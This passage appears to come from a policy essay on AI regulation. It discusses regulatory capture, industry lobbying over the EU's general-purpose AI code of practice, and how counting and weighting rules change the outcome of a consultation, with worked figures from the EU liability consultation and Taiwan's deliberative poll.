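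In the best-known case of alleged capture, the US Civil Aeronautics Board did not let any new airline onto the main domestic routes between 1938 and when Stigler was writing. Carpenter and Moss think this case probably comes closer than any other American case to passing their test, but they still find the proof of the airlines' intent and action incomplete.

They accept that this strict standard will miss some real capture. Although it suits historians, it is risky for a regulator to rely on because companies seldom write down that they want to harm the public. A regulator can record its meetings or seek independent evidence without first proving that anyone has captured it.

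Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. It is weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than with none. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. It calls for repairing the rules instead of abolishing them.

Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out. Much of the recent concern is about companies getting rules weakened, left unenforced or removed, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to qualify than deregulation by an agency acting on its own. The withdrawal of the EU's liability proposal is therefore a doubtful example of capture, because elected governments had refused to support the proposal.

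Other groups can capture a regulator too. Carpenter and Moss mention unions and activists, who may value some goods more highly than the public does. Creators would also have captured a regulator if they obtained a rule that paid them well at everyone else's expense.

### Do companies get what they ask for?

US agencies publish proposed rules, comments and final rules, so researchers can check whether agencies change rules in the ways commenters want. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. According to a review by Tran and colleagues, earlier studies had found little evidence of such an advantage for business.

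Mass comment campaigns are much less effective. *Lost in the Flood?*, a 2022 study by Balla and colleagues, found that they had little measurable influence on final rules. This is consistent with the law, under which the number of comments carries no weight.

How much influence a study finds depends heavily on what the researchers count. Love's analysis of federal rules showed that agencies often cite well-resourced groups only to reject what they want, so a researcher who treated citations as a sign of influence would count some of industry's defeats as victories. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) found that the US financial markets regulator cited members of Congress more when their comments were of higher quality, but no more when they held powerful positions. That is encouraging, but this result also concerns citations, so it doesn't show whether the members got what they asked for.

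Other researchers have compared the texts directly. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 pairs, each made up of a comment and a provision that the agency had changed or added after the comment period:

| Relation between comment and final rule | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The rule adopts specific wording from the comment | 13.8% |
| The rule meets the comment's concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
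| Same topic, no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

Agencies adopted commenters' wording in the final rule more often for new provisions (26% of pairs) than for amended ones (10.8%). But all 1,000 pairs concerned text that had changed, so the results don't cover the many provisions that agencies leave unchanged.

An older study of economically important rules, *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when the comment was about substance. Comments on a rule's legal basis received the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy.

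A whole rule is too coarse a unit for this kind of research, since a company may care about only one exemption. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) therefore split environmental rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a pollution threshold, and matched each with the comments that addressed it. Tran and colleagues count this study among those that find, at best, weak links between commenters' requests and the content of final rules.

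None of these comparisons can detect influence that came before the proposal. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research showing that organised interests have extensive influence before and during the comment period. A company that has already persuaded an agency wants the proposal to stay as it is, and if it does, the data look the same as if the agency had ignored every comment.

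### Who brings the evidence on AI?

In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a subtler route to regulatory capture, which she called information capture. A company can gain control over a decision by supplying so much technical material that officials and opponents cannot keep up. AI regulation seems especially vulnerable to this, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else.

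Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in the 2,664 comments on AI left after cleaning their collection. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. When they checked it against documents that people had marked up by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form. The researchers then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length, organisation and consultation.

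| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of equal length | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times | 1.74–3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times | 1.83–2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 times | 1.29–3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times | 1.33–2.08 |
| Individual | 0.62 times | 0.48–0.79 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, which implies roughly nine or ten for a university or a campaign group. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their trade associations.

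The researchers also expected companies to cite their own work more than other groups did, but they found no reliable difference. About half of business comments cited something the company had produced. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of the self-citation. These included ten businesses, 13 civil society organisations and nine universities.

When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of the papers were preprints, which other scientists had not yet formally reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a lead for further study. Companies' own papers made up 16% of the research they cited, compared with 40% for universities. This contradicts a statement elsewhere in the study that businesses cite their own research most often.

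These results are evidence against the idea that companies capture AI policy by overwhelming officials with citations. Tran and colleagues add that citing so little is inconsistent with companies' demands for "evidence-based policymaking", and they suspect that these demands may be a way to delay rules. The inconsistency is real, but it does not prove that companies want delay.

The study is a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it appears. She was concerned about volume, and holding length constant removes much of its effect. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, although Holm and Goodwin describe organised interests as submitting enormous comments, apparently to fill the record for later lawsuits. A count of citations also misses information that only a developer has. A company that reports how its own model behaved in testing has nothing to cite, and a regulator may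 have no way to check the report.

Citing many sources does not make a commenter impartial. Because civil society organisations drew on every kind of source, Tran and colleagues describe them as "honest brokers" who widen a regulator's options. But the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, and a campaign group can cite forty papers that all support its position.

### Influence that leaves no comment

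Comments are also only the most public way to reach a regulator. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies have an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Officials may depend on a company's experts to explain the technology, or hope to work for the company one day. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and later took a senior job at a company the agency regulated. They call capture plausible in such cases but say more evidence is needed.

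For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry exerts influence. The experts most often mentioned these channels:

| Channel | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems politicians discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through funding and jobs | 10 |
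| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Most of this influence would never appear in a consultation file. A company that persuades ministers to think of AI policy as a race with China has gained a lot before anyone drafts a consultation question. The experts mainly worried about missing or weak rules, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others, which is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's version. A regulator can use 17 interviews to decide where to look for capture, but not to estimate how often it happens. Some of these channels are also very hard to judge by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook may sincerely believe she reached it alone.

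### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a good case to test for capture, because outsiders could compare its drafts, and journalists and campaigners obtained some of the lobbying papers. The AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The voluntary code describes how these companies can show they comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with support from the Commission's AI Office.

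Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session. Developers took part in the same working groups as everyone else but also had their own workshops with the experts in charge. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), this was because the code is mainly addressed to these companies. The Commission promised that all participants would receive minutes.

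The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that about 350 other organisations had no access to the developers' workshops and, according to its sources, never received the minutes. In the general meetings, participants could not speak freely or use a chat. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

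Google made the opposite complaint at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, because Google was counting participants and the campaigners were comparing access. Olson's argument suggests that access matters more. A campaign group with one person following the whole process gains little from having hundreds of others on the same video call.

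The Commission had a reasonable case for meeting developers separately, because developers know which tests are feasible and would have to run them. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. But the code is also meant to protect people who will never sign it, which was a good reason to give their representatives similar meetings while the text could still be changed.

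The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, counted large technology companies among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, which could affect what the drafters noticed. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic.

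### What changed between the drafts

The third draft, of March 2025, differed from the second in several ways that developers had wanted:

| Issue | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers of the most advanced models must assess the risk | Optional list of risks to consider |
| Safety documents | Developers encouraged to publish them, with redactions | Publication only where necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks |
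| Datasets from other companies | Check for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
| Independent outside assessment | Required | Stronger requirement, starting before release |

The change in the last row was in the opposite direction. The digital rights group CDT criticised the draft in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), but welcomed that change and a new duty to have a process for deciding not to release a dangerous model.

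The change on discrimination is the strongest evidence for capture. Google and Microsoft had both asked for it, in identical wording, in confidential papers to EU governments. It is less certain that these requests caused the change, because the drafters gave their own legal reason for it. They read the AI Act as covering only systemic risks that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, and thought other laws dealt better with discrimination.

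The first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is easier to apply than usual because the AI Act defines the public interest. Its description of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, so CDT argued that the drafters had read it too narrowly. The other laws mostly apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. CDT also cited research in which larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers, so discrimination may grow with capability after all. Several politicians who negotiated the Act agreed that the draft departed from it. Their view matters, but it doesn't settle what the Act means.

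Another reason for the change looks more like deference to industry. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from campaign groups and academics, some people defended the draft as easy to comply with because it built on safety frameworks that many companies already used. But according to the letter, all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child abuse material. A regulator can sensibly borrow good industry practice, but current practice is not proof of what the law requires.

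The letter also expressed concern that the experts were under "huge pressure" to weaken the code so that more companies would sign. This pressure may explain more of the industry's influence than the workshops do. A voluntary code achieves very little if no large developer accepts it, so every developer could bargain by threatening not to sign. Meta had said that it would not sign without significant changes. EU legislators gave companies this power by leaving important details of the Act to a voluntary code.

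The final text satisfied neither side. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the technology association CCIA still found it too prescriptive and thought some copyright provisions had become worse for companies. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, said that developers had won "important concessions" but that members of the European Parliament had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The code, which Meta refused to sign, commits developers that sign it not to bypass paywalls and to keep their crawlers away from websites known for piracy.

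Complaints from both sides do not prove that a text is balanced, since either side can complain about any result. Benifei and other members also protested that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency. They wrote that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while nobody had consulted the Parliament. If so, the companies had an advantage when the last changes were made.

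The evidence shows privileged access, coordinated lobbying, and at least one important change that matched what the lobbyists wanted. On discrimination, a charge of corrosive capture is plausible, but it depends on a disputed reading of the Act and on an unproven link between the lobbying and the drafters' decision. For the code as a whole, the evidence supports at most weak capture. The public is probably better off with a code that includes outside assessments and some copyright commitments than with no code.

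### When a developer asks for regulation

Stigler's original worry also applies when an AI company asks for stricter rules. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for developers of frontier models in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

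The suspicion has a sound economic basis, because safety rules often have fixed costs, which a large company can spread over far more sales than a small one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that rules can favour large companies in this way even when they benefit the public overall. Established drug companies can afford the trials that the FDA requires more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

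The obvious reply to Sacks is that Anthropic would have to obey the law too. The waiting period would most affect whichever company had the strongest model, and a law limited to frontier developers would exempt most start-ups. The EU's code has a similar structure. In its third draft, 16 of the 18 commitments applied only to providers of the most advanced models (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025).

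That reply is good but incomplete, because a challenger would come under the law just as it became a serious competitor, with less money for evaluators and lawyers than established companies have. Stigler's own evidence does not settle the matter, since he found that political decisions often favour small firms. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%.

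The charge against Amodei is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The proposal has not yet changed any policy, and publicly asking for a law shows action but not an intention to put Anthropic's interests ahead of the public's. Sacks would need to argue that the risks are too small to justify the rules, or that other rules would reduce them equally well with less harm to competition. Developers that oppose the law also have money at stake, so their opposition is no better evidence of what serves the public than Anthropic's support.

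Legislators can assess how much each provision would cost a smaller competitor and how much it would improve safety. Outside testing for dangerous capabilities could be worth its cost even if it helped Anthropic. Requiring a company to employ a large permanent compliance staff, regardless of what its models can do, would be much harder to defend.

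## Whose views should count for more, and how does the counting rule change the result?

Even a regulator that is free of capture has to decide how much weight to give each view. Consultation law mostly leaves this to officials, who may side with a minority if they can give their reasons. Many officials still count responses. The European Commission, for example, cited the fact that 63% of businesses opposed shifting the burden of proof. Any such count depends on whose answers officials choose to include and how much weight they give each one.

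### Grounds for giving a view more weight

The simplest rule counts every person equally. The paper *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* says that political theorists widely consider equal weight for each individual's opinion the defining feature of democracy. It quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who based the idea on the "intrinsically equal worth" of all human beings. Under this rule, an official can't tilt the result by deciding that some people matter more. But it suits elections better than consultations, where one submission may come from a single citizen and another from an association of several thousand firms, and people who don't respond aren't counted.

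Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be proportional to people's stakes in a decision. Stakes are the effects on how well a person's life goes, so money and strong feelings don't automatically give anyone a larger say. They accept equal votes in general elections, where everyone's stakes are comparable. But when stakes are plainly unequal, they think equal votes show too little respect for the people with the most to lose, because people who are barely affected can outvote them.

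Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, describe three people who vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person and slightly bothers the other two, so equal votes defeat all three proposals by two to one. Suppose each person would gain 5 points from their own proposal and lose 1 from each of the others. Passing all three would leave everyone 3 points better off. If votes were proportional to stakes, each proposal would pass by 5 to 2. A regulator can make the same mistake by consulting on measures one at a time and dropping each one that most respondents mildly dislike.

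Weighting views by stake requires somebody to measure the stakes, and a large company can always point to a large sum. Angell and Huseby, who favour this weighting, reply that a larger sum does not necessarily mean a stronger interest. A billionaire with many investments may have less at stake in one of them than a few poor people have in a place their way of life depends on. By the same reasoning, €10,000 in lost fees could matter more to an illustrator than €10 million does to a big developer.

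Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also allow extra weight for people who are badly off. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about what justice requires, and that a weighting scheme that builds in one answer takes this decision away from them. That is a serious problem for an agency, which has no mandate to choose a theory of justice. Their other criticism seems mistaken. They say the scheme would give someone hugely affected and someone barely affected the same weight if both were equally well off, but in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, a person's weight is the difference the decision makes to her situation.

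Anyone weighing stakes first has to know whose to include. Under the all affected interests principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) argues that people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. The principle is useful in AI policy because it draws attention to people who rarely respond, such as rejected job applicants.

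It is hard to limit who counts as affected, though. An EU rule on training data affects novelists in Kenya and chatbot users in Brazil. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Goodin defends the principle even though it seems to imply that everyone in the world should have a vote. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepts that an ideal democracy could let everyone vote, but would have to limit what they vote on. Goodin and Tanasoca later proposed giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, so that people with many interests would not get more votes overall. But as Angell and Huseby point out, someone could then have less say in a decision that matters to her because she already had a vote in a powerful country elsewhere.

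Experts' views should count for more when everybody wants the same thing and people differ only in what they know. If passengers and engineers both want the sensor that fails least often, the engineers' judgement should dominate. John Stuart Mill went much further and wanted to give educated people extra votes in elections. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this because knowledge gives nobody the right to represent other people's interests. They want experts to gain influence by persuading others with reasons stated in public. This matters for AI because many of the people who understand a system best work for its developer. An engineer can tell a regulator whether a robot's logs would be enough to explain a crash, but her training doesn't help to decide who should bear the loss if they aren't.

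An agency that applies a statute often can't choose freely among these grounds, because the legislature has told it what to pursue. This gives its weighting democratic authority and makes it more predictable. But laws and policies on AI usually have several purposes, which can favour different sides, so the purposes settle the weighting only if someone has ranked them first. In its impact assessment on liability, the European Commission called business views on strict liability "of particular relevance" because it wanted to promote the rollout of AI. It also wanted equal protection for people harmed by AI, which could equally have justified giving particular relevance to their views.

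A regulator can also weigh the reasons people give, regardless of who gives them or how many people do. The philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens should settle basic political questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept, which he called public reason. "This rule will cost us money" fails this test because it gives nobody else a reason to oppose the rule. "Small firms could not get insurance" and "the company can find out what its robot did and the family can't" both pass if they are true. But a good lawyer can express almost any interest in public-spirited language, and good reasons usually remain on both sides after the regulator discards the ones that fail.

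### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists group such arguments by where a decision's legitimacy comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from policies that work for them. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consulting interest groups.

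Equal votes, stakes and the all-affected principle mainly concern input legitimacy. Expertise mostly concerns output legitimacy, and giving reasons in public concerns throughput legitimacy. This helps explain why developers and affected publics often fail to address each other's objections. A developer who says a rule won't work and a campaigner who says nobody asked the people it affects are both questioning the rule's legitimacy, and both may be right.

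Good results can partly make up for limited participation, and wide participation can partly make up for mediocre results. A careful procedure can't make up for failures in both, but carelessness can discredit a rule that would otherwise be acceptable. In the consultation on liability, the Commission's procedure was fairly good because it published the answers by group and explained its choices, despite errors in its figures. Participation was weak, with 233 self-selected respondents, and there were no results because the Commission withdrew the proposal.

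### The same answers under different rules

Those published answers let us test how much the counting rule matters. Four of the measures were disclosure of evidence, an inference against a company that refuses to disclose, a presumption that a breach by an AI system's provider caused the harm, and the same presumption for a breach by its professional user. The European Commission reported support from three groups: citizens, businesses, and a combined group of consumer organisations, research institutions and non-governmental organisations.

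For disclosure, 80 of 92 citizens, 30 of 32 organisations and 28 of 86 businesses were in favour. Here are three ways to combine them:

- **Pool all the answers.** 80 + 30 + 28 = 138 in favour, out of 210, or 65.7%.
- **Average the groups.** (87.0% + 93.8% + 32.6%) ÷ 3 = 71.1%.
- **Take the least favourable group.** Businesses, at 32.6%.

The same calculations for all four measures give these results:

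| Measure | Pooled | Average of groups | Least favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 138 of 210 (65.7%) | 71.1% | 32.6% |
| Inference from refusal | 117 of 209 (56.0%) | 57.8% | 22.1% |
| Provider presumption | 134 of 209 (64.1%) | 67.2% | 30.2% |
| User presumption | 104 of 209 (49.8%) | 52.7% | 34.9% |

The user presumption ranks last if the regulator pools the answers or averages the groups, but first if it judges each option by the group least favourable to it. These methods reflect different ideas of fairness. Pooling gives every submission equal weight, while averaging gives every group equal weight, so one organisation counts for nearly three times as much as one citizen. Judging by the least favourable group makes sense if the regulator needs everyone's cooperation, but less sense if that group is reluctant because it would have to pay.

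The user presumption's first place also depends on which business figures are correct. The Commission reverses them in one passage, and if that passage is right, business support for the user presumption was only 29.1% and disclosure comes first. The Commission also reports that 114 of all 225 respondents supported the provider presumption, but the three groups alone contain 134 supporters, so at least one figure must be wrong. The Commission may have attached the 114 to the wrong question, because that total would fit the user presumption, which had 104 supporters in those groups.

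Another weakness of pooling is that the result depends on how many people from each side respond. If twice as many businesses had answered in the same proportions, 38 of 172 would have favoured the inference from refusal, instead of 19 of 86. With the 77 citizens and 21 organisations in favour, total support would have been 136 out of 295 (46.1%), which is no longer a majority, even though nobody had changed their mind.

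Averaging avoids this problem, but the result depends on how the groups are drawn. Suppose the Commission had reported companies and business associations separately, and both had shown the same level of support as businesses as a whole. Businesses would then have made up two of the four groups, and average support for the inference from refusal would have fallen from 57.8% to 48.9%. A regulator that averages should therefore fix its groups before it sees the answers.

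A regulator could also weight each group by its population size. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) studies how many votes delegates should have when they represent groups of different sizes. Weights should follow the square root of group size if people's preferences do not depend on their group, but weights proportional to size soon become fairer if opinion splits along group lines. Opinion on liability clearly splits that way, and citizens vastly outnumber businesses, so in practice the citizens' answers would decide the result. The provider presumption would then come first, with 90.1% against 87.0% for disclosure.

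None of these figures shows what Europeans think, because the respondents selected themselves and better arithmetic can't correct for that. The decimal places are only there to make the calculations easy to check.

The Commission also asked people to rank eight options. It emphasised that 75% gave first place to an option that would adapt national liability rules. But six of the eight options would do that, so about 75% would have chosen one of them if everybody had picked a favourite at random.

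The average ranks are more informative. "No EU action" averaged 5.87, on a scale where 8 is worst, and no other option averaged worse than 4.44. Yet 14% of respondents ranked it first, compared with 11% for easing the burden of proof only in claims against producers. So "no EU action" beats that option on first choices but loses to it on average rank, because an option can have loyal supporters and still be near the bottom of most people's lists.

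### What Arrow proved

It would be convenient if a better formula could end these disagreements. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no formula based only on rankings can do everything one might reasonably want. His theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more voters (but a finite number) into one collective ranking of at least three options. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

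1. Whatever rankings the voters submit, the rule produces a complete and consistent collective ranking. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
2. If every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
3. The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B, and not on where anyone places C.
4. No single voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always prevails whatever the others want.

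Majority voting between pairs of options fails the first condition. Imagine three groups with equal votes choosing between disclosure alone, presumptions and strict liability:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer groups | Strict liability | Presumptions | Disclosure |
| Developers | Disclosure | Strict liability | Presumptions |
| Insurers | Presumptions | Disclosure | Strict liability |

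In this invented example, the developers' first choice is disclosure, the mildest rule. Their second is strict liability, which they can insure against, and their last is presumptions, which courts might apply unpredictably. Strict liability beats presumptions by two groups to one, presumptions beat disclosure by two to one, and disclosure beats strict liability by two to one, so no option wins overall. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

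Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result. If officials first compare strict liability with presumptions and then compare the winner with disclosure, disclosure wins. If they start with disclosure and presumptions, strict liability wins. Using average ranks would avoid the cycle but break the third condition, because adding or removing one option can reverse the order of two others.

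Arrow's theorem shows that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but many actual sets cause no trouble. If the developers had ranked the options from mildest to strictest, for example, presumptions would have beaten both alternatives. There is also no paradox in choosing an option that every group agrees is better. The theorem therefore doesn't support the conclusion, which people sometimes draw from it, that collective choices are arbitrary and officials may as well do what they like.

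More importantly, the theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, which contain no information about how much anyone gains or loses. Suppose a regulator could estimate how good each option would be for each group, on a common scale:

| | Disclosure | Presumptions | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer groups | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Developers | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Insurers | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 18 | 17 |

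The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle has gone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey show that cycles never occur if each voter's weight equals how much that voter has at stake between the two options. Consumer groups, with 2 points at stake, and developers, with 1, prefer strict liability to presumptions. Insurers, with 4 at stake, prefer presumptions, which therefore win by 4 to 3. Presumptions also beat disclosure by 7 to 5, and strict liability beats disclosure by 8 to 7. The order always matches the totals if everyone votes according to their interests and the regulator calculates the weights separately for each pair.

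### How strongly do people really feel?

The hard part is getting reliable numbers for that table. If the developers supplied their own, they could raise their score for disclosure from 8 to 11, and disclosure would win with 19 points. Consumer groups could respond by raising their score for strict liability from 10 to 13, which would bring its total to 20. Soon every group would be greatly exaggerating how much it stood to lose.

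Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme is less vulnerable to manipulation than it looks, because it separates how much a person has at stake from which side she is on. Once someone else has set the weights, a voter choosing between two options does best by voting honestly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think outsiders can often judge the rough size of people's stakes without knowing what they want. For liability, a regulator could estimate stakes from accident rates, typical losses and insurance cover, without asking anyone how upset they would be.

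Self-selection can sometimes have a similar effect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a 40% minority with a lot at stake, which would lose if everyone voted but wins if enough of the barely affected majority stay at home. A heavily one-sided consultation might therefore be a crude measure of how much respondents have at stake, as it probably was when creators wrote to the British government. But this works only for people who know that the decision affects them and have time to respond.

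A regulator could also limit exaggeration by giving each respondent 100 points to divide among the measures, so that nobody could call every one vital. Respondents could still concentrate their points on whichever measure seemed likely to be rejected. Surveys in which people must give up one thing to get another, like those on the risks patients would accept, are harder to manipulate, especially if the researchers choose the participants.

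Regulators should take particular care with a developer's statements about what it will do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count threats as an illegitimate source of influence and the ability to give good reasons as a legitimate one. "We will withdraw our product if you adopt this rule" can be a threat or a reason. It is evidence if the developer shows that the rule would cost more than the product earns. If the developer could comply at a profit and hopes to frighten officials, it is bargaining, and its statement deserves no extra weight.

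### Scores and weights

Regulators that compare several effects at once often use multi-criteria analysis. They score each option on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight for that criterion's importance, and add up the results. The weights are value judgments, and publishing them lets people see which ones they disagree with.

The European Commission compared its liability options on six criteria, and tried three sets of weights.

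| Weights | Burden-of-proof measures, with or without a later review | Measures plus strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| All six criteria equal (sum of scores) | 24 | 21 |
| Effectiveness, efficiency, coherence and proportionality equal (weighted average) | 4 | 3.42 |
| The Commission's political priorities (weighted average) | 4 | 3.3 |

The Commission tested whether different weights would change the result, but no set of weights could have produced a different winner. The burden-of-proof measures scored 4 on every criterion, while strict liability scored 3 on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality, and 4 on the rest. The test therefore doesn't show that the result is robust.

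The scores deserved the test instead, especially the equal marks for preventing a lack of compensation. With a score of 5 on that criterion, strict liability would win for anybody who cared more about compensation than about legal certainty, coherence and proportionality combined. (That uses the efficiency score in the Commission's tables, which is 4. The text gives 3, which would make it harder for strict liability to win.)

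The weighting based on the Commission's political priorities gave compensation 10% and those three criteria 70%. The Commission justified the emphasis on coherence and proportionality partly by member states' wish to limit interference with their traditional civil law. That wish is relevant to a body that needs governments' agreement. Someone injured by a robot would probably choose different weights, and she could use the published numbers to calculate how different they would have to be to change the result.

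A regulator can make such an analysis much more useful by settling the weights before scoring the options and stating what would have to change for another option to win. It could also have a representative sample of the public set the weights, and leave the scoring to people with evidence. Without these steps, officials can adjust the weights or scores until the total supports what they already wanted to do.

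### What to count

Counting works for questions about what people want, if the sample is properly chosen. A regulator can count how many photographers would use an opt-out, whether small firms would rather have one strict European rule or 27 milder national ones, and how much extra people would pay for a delivery service with insured robots. It should publish the results by group and check whether another reasonable counting rule would change how the options rank. If it would, the regulator cannot justify its choice by the numbers alone.

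Regulators need evidence to settle questions of fact, however many people share an opinion about them. If 90% of businesses expect insurance premiums to double, this shows that they are worried and gives officials a good reason to ask insurers for data, but it doesn't show that premiums will double. The public's belief that a company's records would help an injured person prove her case also needs evidence, and some respondents to the liability consultation doubted it.

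Whether a measure falls within a statute is a legal question, and whether it respects people's rights is both a legal and a moral one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that basic rights and fair voting have the same foundation, since a person has by far the largest stake in her own thoughts and bodily safety. On that view, a majority has no authority to vote such rights away.

The hardest questions combine all of these. A survey could measure how citizens weigh compensation against the price of new services, and accident data could show what each rule would cost. But when a robot has hit a pushchair and nobody can find out why, someone still has to argue that the company or the family should bear the loss, and defend that choice to whichever has to pay.

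## Can deliberation and negotiation narrow the disagreement?

Surveys and consultations mostly record what people already think. A regulator can instead bring citizens together to hear evidence before they answer, or bring companies and campaigners together to look for terms they can all accept.

Evidence can change people's opinions but rarely changes their interests. A citizen who wants platforms to publish their algorithms may change her mind when she hears that fraudsters could exploit the details, and she loses nothing by doing so. But discussion doesn't reduce the €10 million a developer would owe under a new liability rule, so its managers may fully understand an injured family's position and still oppose the rule. A company usually changes its position only if the terms of the rule change or its alternative to a deal gets worse.

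### Citizens chosen by lot

To set up a mini-public, organisers invite a large number of people at random. From those who accept, they select a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Specialists with different views check the reading material for balance, and members discuss it in small groups.

In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen members write recommendations together. The EPFL AI Center in Switzerland held one on AI in November 2025, with 40 citizens over four days. A group this small can think a problem through, but percentages from 40 people would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

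A deliberative poll involves more people and doesn't ask them to agree. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample, give people balanced material, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Average opinions often shift substantially. Polarised groups can also move closer together on complex policy questions, though less readily on issues tied to identity. Liability is probably mostly a complex policy question, but training data may be tied to identity because many artists see their work as part of who they are.

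### What Taiwanese citizens changed their minds about

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan held a deliberative poll on how large online platforms should deal with false and AI-generated content. The organisers texted 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 usable replies, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. They chose participants by age, sex and region, and 447 people took part for an afternoon.

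Seven experts advised on the reading material, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Participants then talked online in groups of about ten. The software timed speakers and encouraged quiet participants to speak. Each group put forward two questions for a panel of eight specialists.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
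| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Large fines for platforms whose misuse of AI does harm | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspension of offending AI systems until review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use on content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

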